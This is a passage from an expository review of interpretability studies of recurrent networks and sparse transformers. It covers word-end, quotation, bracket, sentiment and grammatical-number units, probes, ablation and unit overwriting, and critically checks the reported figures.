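The "Latinate suffix unit" has a similar problem. According to Kementchedjhieva and Lopez, it appears to recognise contexts that are likely to precede -ion and its variants. Its top contexts end in "inform", "concentra", "recrea", "accommoda" and "introdu", all stems that can take such a suffix. However, the last two contexts in full are "was accommoda" and "Reyes introdu", where the grammar calls for "accommodated" and "introduced". The unit may respond to the stem whether or not -ion is likely to follow. Comparing its activation after "was accommoda" and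 "the accommoda" could test this.

### Testing the word unit

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez studied the third unit more closely. Four of its five top contexts end with a complete word ("predictions", "relativism", "contributions" and "connections"). The fifth ends with "were contract", which probably continues as "contracted". On the phrase "its daily paper) grew accordingly", the unit often peaked at the ends of words, but also after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly". They named it the word unit and considered whether it signals that a familiar string has just ended or simply predicts a space.

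They had two reasons to prefer the first explanation. The unit did not peak at the closing bracket after "paper", although a space usually follows a closing bracket. Across the whole training text, its activation also had a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability that the model gave to a space, so a linear relation between the two would account for less than 1% of the variation.

This is good evidence against a space predictor, but it also limits how well the unit can mark the ends of words, since most words are followed by a space. Let $u$ be the unit's activation, $s$ the model's probability of a space, and $w$ whether a space really comes next. Any three correlations must satisfy

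$$r_{uw} \le r_{us}\,r_{sw} + \sqrt{(1 - r_{us}^2)(1 - r_{sw}^2)}$$

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez report $r_{us} = 0.08$ but not $r_{sw}$, which measures how well the model predicts spaces. If $r_{sw}$ were 0.8, the unit's correlation with real spaces could be at most 0.66, and if it were 0.9, at most 0.51. So if the model predicts spaces well, the unit can't be a clean detector of word ends. It could still mark the ends of familiar strings, many of which lie inside longer words, which is how they interpret it.

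A year later, Hahn and Baroni, in *Tabula Nearly Rasa*, ruled out spaces as an explanation by training character-level networks on Wikipedia text without them. They also scored every unit instead of searching by eye. They took 10,000 positions, half at the last character of a word, and correlated each unit's activation with whether the position was a word end. In the LSTMs, the best unit's correlation was 0.58 for English, 0.69 for German and 0.57 for Italian. An earlier version of the analysis missed all three units because it required a correlation of at least 0.70.

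Hahn and Baroni then compared the best English unit with the whole hidden layer. Their measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the marked boundaries that are real) with recall (the share of the real boundaries that are marked):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A threshold on the one unit scored 87.7 on running text, compared with 93.0 for a classifier that used the full layer. In a stricter test, on words not seen in training, the unit was right 77.5% of the time and the full layer 90.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The single unit therefore carried much of the information about word ends, but not all of it.

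The errors fit the idea that these units mark the ends of familiar strings. The English unit peaked after "but" in the surname "Buttrich". The German unit split "Hauptaufgabe" (main task) into "haupt", "auf" and "gabe", and the Italian unit did not peak inside the fixed phrase "in seguito a" (following).

However, removing the spaces introduces a new rival hypothesis, that the unit tracks the model's uncertainty. Without spaces, the next letter is hard to predict once a word has ended, so such a unit would peak in many of the same places, possibly including the one after "but" in "Buttrich". Correlating the unit's activation with the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty, would test this.

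### What the segmentation probe adds

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez also trained a probe, a second LSTM, to divide words into morphemes. The probe read the language model's hidden state after each character and predicted whether a boundary came next, while the language model's weights stayed fixed. They used 2,275 words with known divisions, each shown after up to 15 different passages from Wikipedia.

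The probe's overall F1 was 53.3. An earlier system designed for this task had reached 86.5, but it could see the letters after each boundary as well as those before. The breakdown is more informative than the total:

| Type of boundary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside a word, where a word could end (drink+ing) | 76.6 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| inside a word, where no word could end (dis+like) | 23.1 | 34.2 | 27.6 |
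| actual end of a word | 98.5 | 84.4 | 90.9 |

The model seems to have learned where words end and applied this to the parts of words. For example, the probe wrongly divided "antenna" after "ant", which is a word. The probe's output also depended on context. It marked a boundary after "in" in "included" when the word followed "the English term propaganda", where "in" could have been the next word. It did not mark one after "in" in "intensely" when the word followed "the Himalayan regions of", where "in" would be ungrammatical. One exception is the very common suffix -ion, which the probe correctly separated from "acquisit", although that is not a word.

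The original guess therefore needs narrowing. "Breaked" and "indicatement" suggested that the model tracks where word parts end, but "break" and "indicate" are also complete words. A model that tracked only where a word could end might have produced both invented words.

The probe's results reveal little about the word unit itself, because the probe took all 256 units as input and had its own memory. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez didn't train a classifier on the word unit alone, as Hahn and Baroni later did with theirs. They also didn't switch the unit off, so we don't know whether the model needs it to produce words like "breaked". They call themselves "lucky" to have found such an interpretable unit and warn that other character-level models may not have one. Hahn and Baroni's results in three languages make luck a less likely explanation, but their best units in simpler recurrent networks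 without LSTM cells had correlations of only 0.40 to 0.46.

### Automating the loop

Language models can now carry out most of these steps. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to features from sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Researchers can study each feature much as they would a hidden unit. GPT-5 received the ten contexts that activated a feature most strongly and proposed four explanations. It then wrote a test text for each one, checked the feature's activation, and accepted, rejected or refined the explanation.

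One feature in the open model Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'", which an automatic system had written from top contexts alone. Han and colleagues' system tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and revised the label to cover only "can't". Another feature had a label about locks in multithreaded code. The system tested "He turned the lock on the door", found no activation, and added to the description that ordinary uses of the word don't activate the feature.

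Han and colleagues tested the revised labels by having a model write new text from them and checking whether that text activated the feature. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate rose from 0.12 with the old labels to 0.67 with the revised ones. At layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, it rose only from 0.12 to 0.23. The revised labels helped less with predicting how active a feature would be on existing text. The test covered only ten features per layer, but the gains suggest that labels based only on top contexts are often too broad.

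Top contexts are still the standard way to describe a feature, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of research notes. One note reports a test of whether they show which of several similar features affects an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 used top contexts to rank groups of three to five similar-looking features by how likely each feature was to change the model's response when inhibited. It scored 0.457 over ten groups, where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5. Adding information about which later features each one connects to improved the score to 0.381.

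In one example, two features both had top contexts about the colour green in computer code, and both were active when the model read a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature's connections suggested that it dealt with the numerical codes programmers use for colours, so Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the hex value of green. This time, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

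## What do systematic analyses of character-level recurrent networks find?

The contexts where a unit is most active don't show how far back a network's memory reaches or how often it fails. To measure these, researchers evaluate the network's predictions over a whole test text or score every unit with the same formula. Karpathy and colleagues took the first approach in 2015, in a paper often remembered for its readable cells.

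### Two texts and 66 networks

Karpathy and colleagues chose one text with little formal structure and one with a great deal. The first was *War and Peace*, which has 3,258,246 characters and is almost entirely English prose. The second was the source code of the Linux kernel, with its files in random order, which has 6,206,996 characters. They kept about 300,000 characters of each for testing.

They compared simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have gates but no separate memory cell. Each design had one, two or three layers and came in up to four sizes, from about 50,000 to 1.3 million parameters. The paper reports results for 33 networks on each text. The measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of

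$$-\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

over all characters $x_t$ of the test text. A loss of $L$ means that the network typically gave the right character a probability of $e^{-L}$. The best network on the novel had a loss of 1.077, or a typical probability of 34%.

Adding a second layer helped in 21 of 22 comparisons, while a third gave mixed results. LSTMs and GRUs clearly beat the simple networks at about 400,000 parameters and above. At smaller sizes, a simple network with several layers sometimes did as well or better.

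### Cells for lines, quotations and code

Karpathy and colleagues examined individual cells in their best LSTMs by colouring each character of a passage according to the cell's value. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and declined slowly until the next line break. Another was on inside quotations. Others were on inside comments and strings or inside the parentheses of an "if" statement, and one became stronger as code indentation deepened.

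An LSTM can produce the line cell's decline in two ways. If the forget gate stays slightly below 1, the value shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step. At 0.97, for example, 12% of it remains after 70 characters, about the length of a line. Or the forget gate can stay at 1 while the input gate lets in a small negative amount at each step. The gate values would show which of these the network learned, but a coloured passage doesn't.

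The quotation cell showed that training could find weights like those of the handwritten cell, which had been in doubt. During training, the correction signal reached back only 100 characters, so the network could not learn directly from anything further away. Yet in one printed example the cell stays on through a quotation of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter patterns and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible because nothing in an LSTM marks the hundredth character, so gates that hold a value that long can keep holding it.

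The paper says that the cells track quotations and comments "reliably", but it doesn't report how many quotations the cell missed.

### What do the gates show about memory?

Karpathy and colleagues also recorded every gate's value on the test text. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when above 0.9, then computed the fraction of time each gate spent in each state.

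Many forget gates were often right-saturated, and several almost always were. Cells with such gates add up their inputs and lose little, so the paper calls them "nearly perfect integrators". No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, so no cell responded only to the current step. No output gate was always open or always shut.

These statistics cover every cell and don't depend on anyone's eye for patterns. But 0.9 is a low bar for long memory. If nothing refreshes a cell, the time it takes to lose half its content depends steeply on the forget gate:

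| Forget gate | Characters until half the content is left | Share left after 230 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 79% |

A gate can count as right-saturated even if its cell forgets most things within a few words. The statistics also show only that a cell retains something. The same gate values could belong to a quotation cell, a line counter or a cell that nobody can interpret.

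In the first layer of every model, the gates spent much less time near either extreme than in the layers above. In the GRU, the first layer seemed to barely use its previous state. Karpathy and colleagues say they "struggle to explain this finding".

### How many cells are readable?

Karpathy and colleagues still picked their example cells by eye. In 2015, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interesting and interpretable. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez later considered about 40 of their 256 units (16%) meaningful. Neither estimate uses a fixed criterion for what counts, so the difference may come from the researchers' judgment as much as from the networks.

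Karpathy's other examples came from a network trained on Wikipedia. One unit was active inside web addresses. Another changed at a roughly steady rate between the double square brackets of a link, which the network could use to track how far into the link it was. Karpathy offered this explanation with a "perhaps" and called such conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state is a large and mostly distributed representation. Many other units may also vary with position, but the picture shows only one.

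### Comparing the network with a 20-gram model

An n-gram model makes a useful baseline because its memory has a known limit. Karpathy and colleagues trained n-gram models that used between one and 20 preceding characters:

| Model | Loss on *War and Peace* | Loss on the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram, 5 characters | 1.232 | 1.097 |
| n-gram, 7 characters | 1.194 | 0.982 |
| n-gram, 20 characters | 1.195 | 0.889 |
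| best recurrent network | 1.077 | 0.829 |

The recurrent networks outperformed the 20-gram model with files of at most 11 megabytes, compared with its 3 gigabytes. Karpathy and colleagues call the overall result "weak evidence" of longer memory, and it doesn't prove that the networks used more than 20 characters of context. Long strings rarely repeat exactly, so on the novel, context beyond the seventh character didn't improve the n-gram model's predictions. The networks could have outperformed it by making better use of those seven characters, for instance by treating similar strings alike.

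Their comparison of individual characters is stronger. For each character, they averaged the probability that a model gave it where it actually came next. On the novel, the LSTM had a clear advantage on the carriage return, which ends a line about every 70 characters. A line of that length holds about a dozen words, so a model without information about its position in the line can assign a line break a probability of only about one in twelve at the end of each word. The 20-gram model's context includes the previous line break only near the start of a line, where another one is unlikely anyway. The line cell is the sort of memory that would help, but nobody tested whether the LSTM's advantage came from it.

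On the kernel code, the LSTM's biggest advantages over the 20-gram model included closing brackets of all three kinds, semicolons and tabs. The 20-gram model had the advantage on most of the digits that stood out. In the 2016 workshop version of the paper, Karpathy and colleagues label the ten characters on which each model had its largest advantage. The 20-gram model's ten include 0, 2, 5 and 9 on the novel, and 3, 7 and 9 on the kernel code. The only digits in the LSTM's ten are 7 and 8, both on the novel. This may be because knowing that a number is due helps little with predicting its digits, whereas an n-gram model can memorise a particular year or constant. Digits are probably rare in the novel, though, so the averages for them may be based on few cases.

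### Which errors remain?

Karpathy and colleagues counted an error wherever the network gave the correct character a probability below 50%. Their best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on the novel's test text, or 42% of its characters. They then removed errors one category at a time, each time imagining a helper that could fix a certain kind of mistake:

| Errors removed | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
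| some n-gram model with at most 9 characters of context got it right | 18% |
| the word had occurred earlier in the text | 6% |
| the word was rare or absent in training | 9% |
| the character followed a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |
| everything else, including punctuation | 30% |

The shares depend on the order of removal, because an error that fits two categories counts only towards the first. Even so, the 18% is striking because the network could keep track of a quotation for hundreds of characters, yet it made many mistakes that a model with a very short memory would have avoided.

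Although the LSTM could keep track of an open quotation, its errors on repeated words show a limit in its memory for names. In "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", the first "Mary" should make the second much easier to predict. But when the LSTM failed on a name the first time, it nearly always failed the second time too, with almost the same pattern of errors, apparently because it had not retained which name had just appeared.

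Karpathy and colleagues repeated the analysis with an LSTM that had one twenty-sixth as many parameters. It made 44,000 more errors, and a short n-gram model would have fixed 36,000 of these. Greater size had therefore helped mainly with local patterns. The researchers inferred that further progress might need new architectures "instead of simply scaling up the basic model".

The experiment could reveal little about scaling. The largest networks had about one parameter for every two characters of the novel's training text, so making them bigger without adding text would have risked memorisation. There were already signs that size helped. Hermans and Schrauwen roughly doubled a network to 9.6 million parameters and trained it for longer in *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), and its loss on Wikipedia text fell from 1.557 to 1.472 bits per character. Karpathy also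 observed that larger or better networks less often made the long-range error of leaving an environment unclosed in LaTeX, the typesetting language.

Architecture also mattered. *Fast-Slow Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mujika, Meier and Steger, 2017) improved the best published results on two character-level benchmarks with a network that processes text on several timescales. Today's transformers combine a new architecture with far greater size. Their attention blocks can look up an earlier "Mary" directly, and Karpathy and colleagues had proposed something similar for this kind of error. The inference was right about the need for new architectures, but it would be wrong as a case against scaling.

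### Scoring every unit

Examining only cells chosen by eye doesn't show what the rest of the network does. In *Character Eyes*, Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein (2019) scored every unit. They studied networks trained to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, rather than language models, with one network for each of 24 languages. In each network, 64 LSTM units read a word from left to right and another 64 read it from right to left.

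For word $w$ and unit $i$, they averaged the size of the activation $h_i^c$ over the characters $c$:

$$b(w,i) = \frac{1}{|w|}\sum_{c=1}^{|w|} |h_i^c|$$

They sorted these averages into 16 bins and computed the mutual information between the bin and the word's part of speech, much as Kádár and colleagues did for kinds of context.

The sum of the 128 units' scores was mostly high for languages that build words from clearly separable pieces, such as Tamil (71.0) and Coptic (58.1). It was low for Arabic (12.6) and Hebrew (11.4), which express grammatical information within the stem, and English had 16.0. In every language, it took between 45 and 56 units to reach half the total. Equal scores would require 64, so no small group of units carried most of the information.

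The analysis used 11 parts of speech, so even a perfect classifier could have at most $\ln 11 \approx 2.4$ nats of information about them, and English's total of 16.0 must count the same information at least six times. Mutual information is also biased upwards in small samples. With 300 words, a hidden unit unrelated to part of speech would score about 0.25 if its values filled all 16 bins, which adds up to 32 over 128 such units. Differences in the amount of text could therefore explain part of the ranking. Irish came second with 62.0, although it doesn't belong to the group with clearly separable pieces.

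A high score for certain units doesn't show that a network needs its information to be in those units. In English, 80% of the units that made up the top half of the total score read from right to left, so they met the suffix first. But when Pinter and colleagues trained new English networks with units reading in only one direction, accuracy was nearly the same for left to right (93.86%) and right to left (93.87%).

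### Testing coded hypotheses

*DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that starts with hypotheses about what units track. The user writes each hypothesis as a short program that outputs a number for every character. A program for finding units that detect the word SELECT in database queries, for example, returns 1 on those six letters and 0 everywhere else. Other programs might return the number of characters so far or the depth of nested parentheses. The system then compares each program's output with every unit's activations, using correlation or a small classifier.

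This makes the search repeatable, but it also creates many chances for coincidental matches. One test compared 512 units with 190 hypotheses, or 97,280 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, nearly 4,900 pairs would pass by chance even if none were related. Sellam and colleagues warn about these false positives and add a check based on changing the input. For a unit that seems to detect conjunctions, the check replaces "and" in "Rick and Morty" with either "or" or "chicken". If the unit does detect conjunctions, its activation should change more with "chicken" than with "or", which is also a conjunction.

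This check showed that some units had been wrongly labelled as tracking nesting depth. Sellam and colleagues trained a small network on strings such as 0(1(2((44)))), in which digits give the current depth of the parentheses. During training, they pushed four of the 16 units to signal a depth of four, and those units scored highly when tested for that role. But replacing a 4 with another digit, which leaves the depth unchanged, altered their activations as much as replacing it with an opening parenthesis, which changes the depth. The units had apparently learned to recognise the character 4. A correlation over ordinary strings could not have revealed this, since the digit and the depth nearly always occurred together.

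They also compared a trained translation network with an untrained copy. Only the trained network had single units that correlated strongly with any of the hypotheses, including a unit that tracked sentence length. But a classifier that used all the units could detect full stops even in the untrained network, so a probe can detect simple properties of the input that the network didn't learn to encode.

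### Circuits for quotations and brackets

Even a well-tested label describes only one unit, not the path from the opening quotation mark to the closing one. That path is hard to follow in ordinary networks because each unit connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, which removed most of the connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

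For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in two steps:

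1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron to the current position, where it determines the closing mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and nine connections. It solves a different problem from the LSTM's quotation cell, because it looks up which kind of mark opened the string and doesn't have to carry information forward. The task also indicates when to close the string, so the circuit doesn't explain how the model determines that.

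For brackets, the model had to decide whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and then uses an attention head to average the detector's value over all the tokens so far:

$$s = \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

A second attention head chooses two closing brackets if $s$ is high enough. The formula shows that $s$ is a density, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a count of nesting depth. For example, if the threshold is 0.15 and a nested list has two opening brackets in its first 10 tokens, then $s = 0.2$ and the model correctly closes both. Once the list reaches 40 tokens, $s$ has fallen to 0.05, and the model closes only one.

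The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability, so the weakness was not limited to sparse models.

The simplified bracket circuit has seven nodes and four connections, but Gao and colleagues simplified it partly by hand, merging components that seemed redundant. Its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, not counting 1,217 that belong to components they left out of the description. Some nodes in their circuits also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

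Some evidence suggests that the quotation mechanism exists in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translated its activations into those of an ordinary one. They changed the sparse model's signal from "double" to "single" and used the maps to apply the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply.

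Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still considered it difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Within that range, researchers can study parts even smaller than neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

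### Balanced brackets in samples and by distance

The samples from 2011 and 2013 showed that recurrent networks usually close their brackets, and the "(ABC et al" experiment showed that one opening bracket could change what came next. Neither showed how closing a bracket depends on the distance from the opening one. When a network generates text, it also determines how long each bracket stays open. If it can track an open bracket for only 60 characters but usually closes it within 20, its samples will look almost perfect.

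Real text removes this advantage, because a human author chose the distance. Hermans and Schrauwen plotted a network's probability of a closing parenthesis throughout a 296-character aside in Wikipedia, but this was a single example, picked for its length. Karpathy and colleagues grouped all the closing braces in the kernel's test text by distance from the opening brace. The kernel is written in C, where braces enclose blocks of code and can be hundreds of characters apart.

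When the braces were up to 20 characters apart, the LSTM gave the closing brace only a slightly higher probability than the 20-gram model did. Beyond that, the opening brace fell outside the 20-gram model's context, and its probability stayed roughly constant at the level a model can achieve from local clues alone. The LSTM's advantage grew until the braces were about 60 characters apart. Karpathy and colleagues' full paper reports that the advantage then slowly declined, whereas the workshop version describes it as roughly constant. Both versions suggest that the network had trouble keeping track of more distant braces.

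Measuring by distance thus added a baseline and a range, which the samples could not supply. A single cell can track the 230-character quotation in a printed example, but the network's average advantage on a similar task stops growing at 60 characters.

Karpathy and colleagues averaged only over places where a brace closed, so their measurement would not penalize a network that also predicted closing braces where none were open. Those extra braces would be visible in a sample.

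The curve also doesn't prove that the LSTM retained the brace itself. Kernel code is indented, and a network that retained the indentation of earlier lines could often predict when a block was about to end. To test this, one could delete the opening brace, keep the indentation, and measure how much the probability of the closing brace falls at each distance. This would extend the minimal pair from 2011 to the distances at which the LSTM begins to fail.

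## What happens to the text when a unit is changed?

To find out what a unit does, researchers change its value while the network runs and measure how the predictions change. Deleting an opening brace from the text can show that the network depends on the brace, but not which unit keeps track of it. Correlation isn't enough either, because a unit that is active whenever a bracket is open may have no effect on the predictions, like the handwritten quotation cell with an output weight of zero. A unit that responds to indentation will also be active inside most blocks of code, even if the network uses other units to close them.

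### Ablation and overwriting

Let $a_i(t)$ be the activation of unit $i$ at step $t$. Ablation replaces it with a value $c$ that carries no information about the current text, and measures what the network loses:

$$a_i(t) \leftarrow c \qquad\qquad \Delta_i = M(\text{intact}) - M(a_i \leftarrow c)$$

Here $M$ is a measure of performance, such as accuracy. The simplest choice is $c = 0$, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a model. Mean ablation instead sets $c$ to the unit's average activation, and resample ablation sets it to the unit's activation on some other text.

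The choice of replacement value matters because an activation has a constant part and a varying part, $a_i = \mu_i + \delta_i$. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_i$. Suppose a unit stays near 5 and rises by 0.1 when a year is about to appear. Setting it to zero changes it 50 times as much as a year does, so if the text then becomes incoherent, the reason may be unrelated to years. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors mean and resample ablation because they keep the model closer to its usual activations. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that harms the predictions least.

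Zero is a poor choice for the quotation cell because the cell normally outputs zero outside quotations, so zeroing it makes the network behave as if no quotation were ever open. Fixing the cell at its mean output also removes the information about whether a quotation is open, but it produces different text. If a fifth of the text lies inside quotations, the mean is about 0.15, and fixing the cell there multiplies the odds of a quotation mark by about 1.8 at every position.

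Overwriting fixes the unit at a value $v$ that it would normally have when the property is present, or absent, and lets the model write:

$$a_i(t) \leftarrow v \ \text{ for every } t \qquad\qquad x_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_t;\; a_i \leftarrow v)$$

Overwriting a unit is the same operation as ablating it, but ablation tests whether the network depends on the unit, while overwriting tests whether the unit can change the text in a particular way. If fixing a supposed year unit at its highest value makes years appear where towns belong, that is much stronger evidence for the label than any list of top contexts.

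An ablation that doesn't visibly change the text is hard to interpret, because other units may carry the same information. A unit's selectivity is also a poor guide to its importance. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews experiments in which highly selective units were no more important under ablation than units with no clear preference.

### The sentiment unit

The best-known case of overwriting a unit comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network, a single-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units, to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. The training text contained 82 million reviews, or 38 billion bytes, and one pass took about a month on four graphics processors.

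Nobody found the unit by reading samples or top contexts. The researchers ran labelled reviews through the trained network, saved the final value $h_n$ of all 4,096 units for each review $n$, and trained a classifier to predict whether the review was positive ($y_n = 1$) or negative ($y_n = -1$). The classifier was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which in its standard form minimises

$$\sum_n \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-y_n (w \cdot h_n + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

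The second term adds a penalty for every nonzero weight, so the classifier keeps only the units that improve its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led the researchers to look more closely and find one that predicted sentiment almost by itself.

On film reviews from IMDB, the unit's final values formed two clearly separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Colouring the reviews by the unit's value showed that it changed sharply after words such as "best" and "horrendous", and also changed at the ends of sentences. In a sentence containing "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and again at the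 full stop.

Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at +1 or −1 for every step while the network generated text. They print five random samples for each setting. The samples at +1 include praise for a hammock and a recommendation for a pair of trousers. Those at −1 include a complaint about a blank package and "a waste of time and money". They conclude that the unit strongly influences what the network generates.

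That is probably right, but the paper gives no success rate and no samples from the unmodified network. If 80% of the network's ordinary reviews were positive, five out of five would be positive about a third of the time without any intervention. Five negative reviews in a row would then be very unlikely, so the negative samples provide most of the evidence. But three of those five open with praise, such as "Great little item", before complaining. The paper also doesn't report what happens when other units are fixed at the same extreme values, or whether the network expresses less sentiment when this unit is ablated.

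Radford and colleagues inferred from the accuracies that almost all of the network's information about sentiment was in this one unit. The figures show only that the unit is nearly sufficient for the classifier. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether it was necessary by retraining the classifier without the unit in its input. Accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB and rose slightly on a set of short film reviews. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on the short reviews, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of these were more accurate than one using the sentiment unit alone.

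So sentiment can be read from many units. But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit only from the classifier's input and left it active in the network. In a recurrent network, each unit can receive every other unit's previous output, so the remaining 4,095 may hold sentiment partly because they received it from the sentiment unit. Zeroing that unit while the network processes the text, then retraining the classifier on the others, would show how much sentiment information they hold without it.

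Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the network's final state depends heavily on the last few words. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every short review cut the accuracy of the full classifier from 91.76% to 52.17%. On IMDB's much longer reviews, one added word made little difference, but ten brought accuracy down to 50.30%. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as an estimate of the review's "local" sentiment.

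In some models, sentiment is spread across many units. In GPT-2 small, according to *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), it is represented along one direction in the residual stream, to which many neurons contribute. One of them seems to respond to "however" when something negative came before. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that zeroing two to four neurons in each layer of a language model sharply reduced an emotion score, which measures the model's internal state rather than the emotion in its text. Zeroing up to 128 per layer reduced the score only a little more.

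### How often does overwriting work?

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, supplied the success rates that the sentiment study lacked. They worked with LSTM networks that translate from English. One half of such a network encodes the English sentence, and the other half writes the translation. For each property, they found the units that best predicted it and overwrote them at the relevant words before the second half began. The new value was

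$$v = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the unit's average on words with one value of the property, such as past tense, and $\mu_2$ is its average on words with the other. The factor $\beta$ sets how far the unit's new value is from $\mu_1$. A program then checked whether the corresponding Spanish word had the intended form.

| Property changed | Units overwritten | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
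| past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| grammatical number | 5 | 37% |
| grammatical gender | 5 | 21% |

In many of the failed attempts to change tense, the verb lost its old tense but didn't gain the new one. At the setting with the highest success rate for tense, translation quality fell by about 2 points on BLEU, a standard score that compares a translation with a human one. Larger changes to the units' values did more damage. As the researchers raised the value of a number unit, the Spanish for "the interested parties" changed from plural to singular, and at the highest values it became "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but meaningless.

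A few hand-picked samples could have made all four properties look controllable. Bau and colleagues suspect that number and gender were harder to change because more units encode them.

### Two units for singular and plural

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ablated units in a different kind of LSTM and found very few that track grammatical number. Their network, described in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, reads Wikipedia text word by word and has two layers of 650 units. A unit that distinguishes "boy" from "boys" need not respond to numerals such as 1921.

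The test was whether the network preferred "greets" or "greet" after openings such as "the boy near the cars". The second noun is an attractor, a word close to the verb with the wrong number. The network passed if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the tests, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Two units stood out, number 776 and number 988:

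| Opening | Intact network | Unit 776 off | Unit 988 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100% | – | – |
| the boys | 100% | – | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |

A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 points. With 600 sentences, accuracy varies by about 2 points by chance, so chance would not produce drops of 30 or 40 points, even in a search through 1,300 units. Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. On sentences from real text, switching off unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while switching off unit 988 had no comparable effect. Lakretz and colleagues take this as a reason to use carefully constructed sentences, because they would have missed unit 988 if they had tested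 only on real text.

The gates show that the units work much like the handwritten quotation cell. When the subject arrives, the input gate opens and writes the subject's number into the cell. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate stays low until the verb, which protects the stored value from the attractor. At the verb, the cell's output weights raise the logits of verbs that match the stored number and lower those of verbs that don't match.

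Agreement over short distances survived the loss of either unit because the network has a second way of tracking number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appeared, then applied it to later words. It worked for a few words but became almost perfectly wrong at the attractor, because the other units had switched to the number of the latest noun. The researchers identified ten of these short-range units, and ablating all ten impaired the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten. Ablating one unit at a time and testing only sentences like "the boys greet" would have suggested that no unit mattered.

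The long-range units also need a signal for when to store a number and when to release it. To find this signal, the researchers trained a regression to predict how deeply each word is nested in the sentence's grammatical structure, and selected the units with the largest weights. Ablating these syntax units together reduced accuracy on most of the sentences with an attractor. The activation of one of them, unit 1150, rises between a subject and its verb and drops immediately after that verb, even when another verb comes in between.

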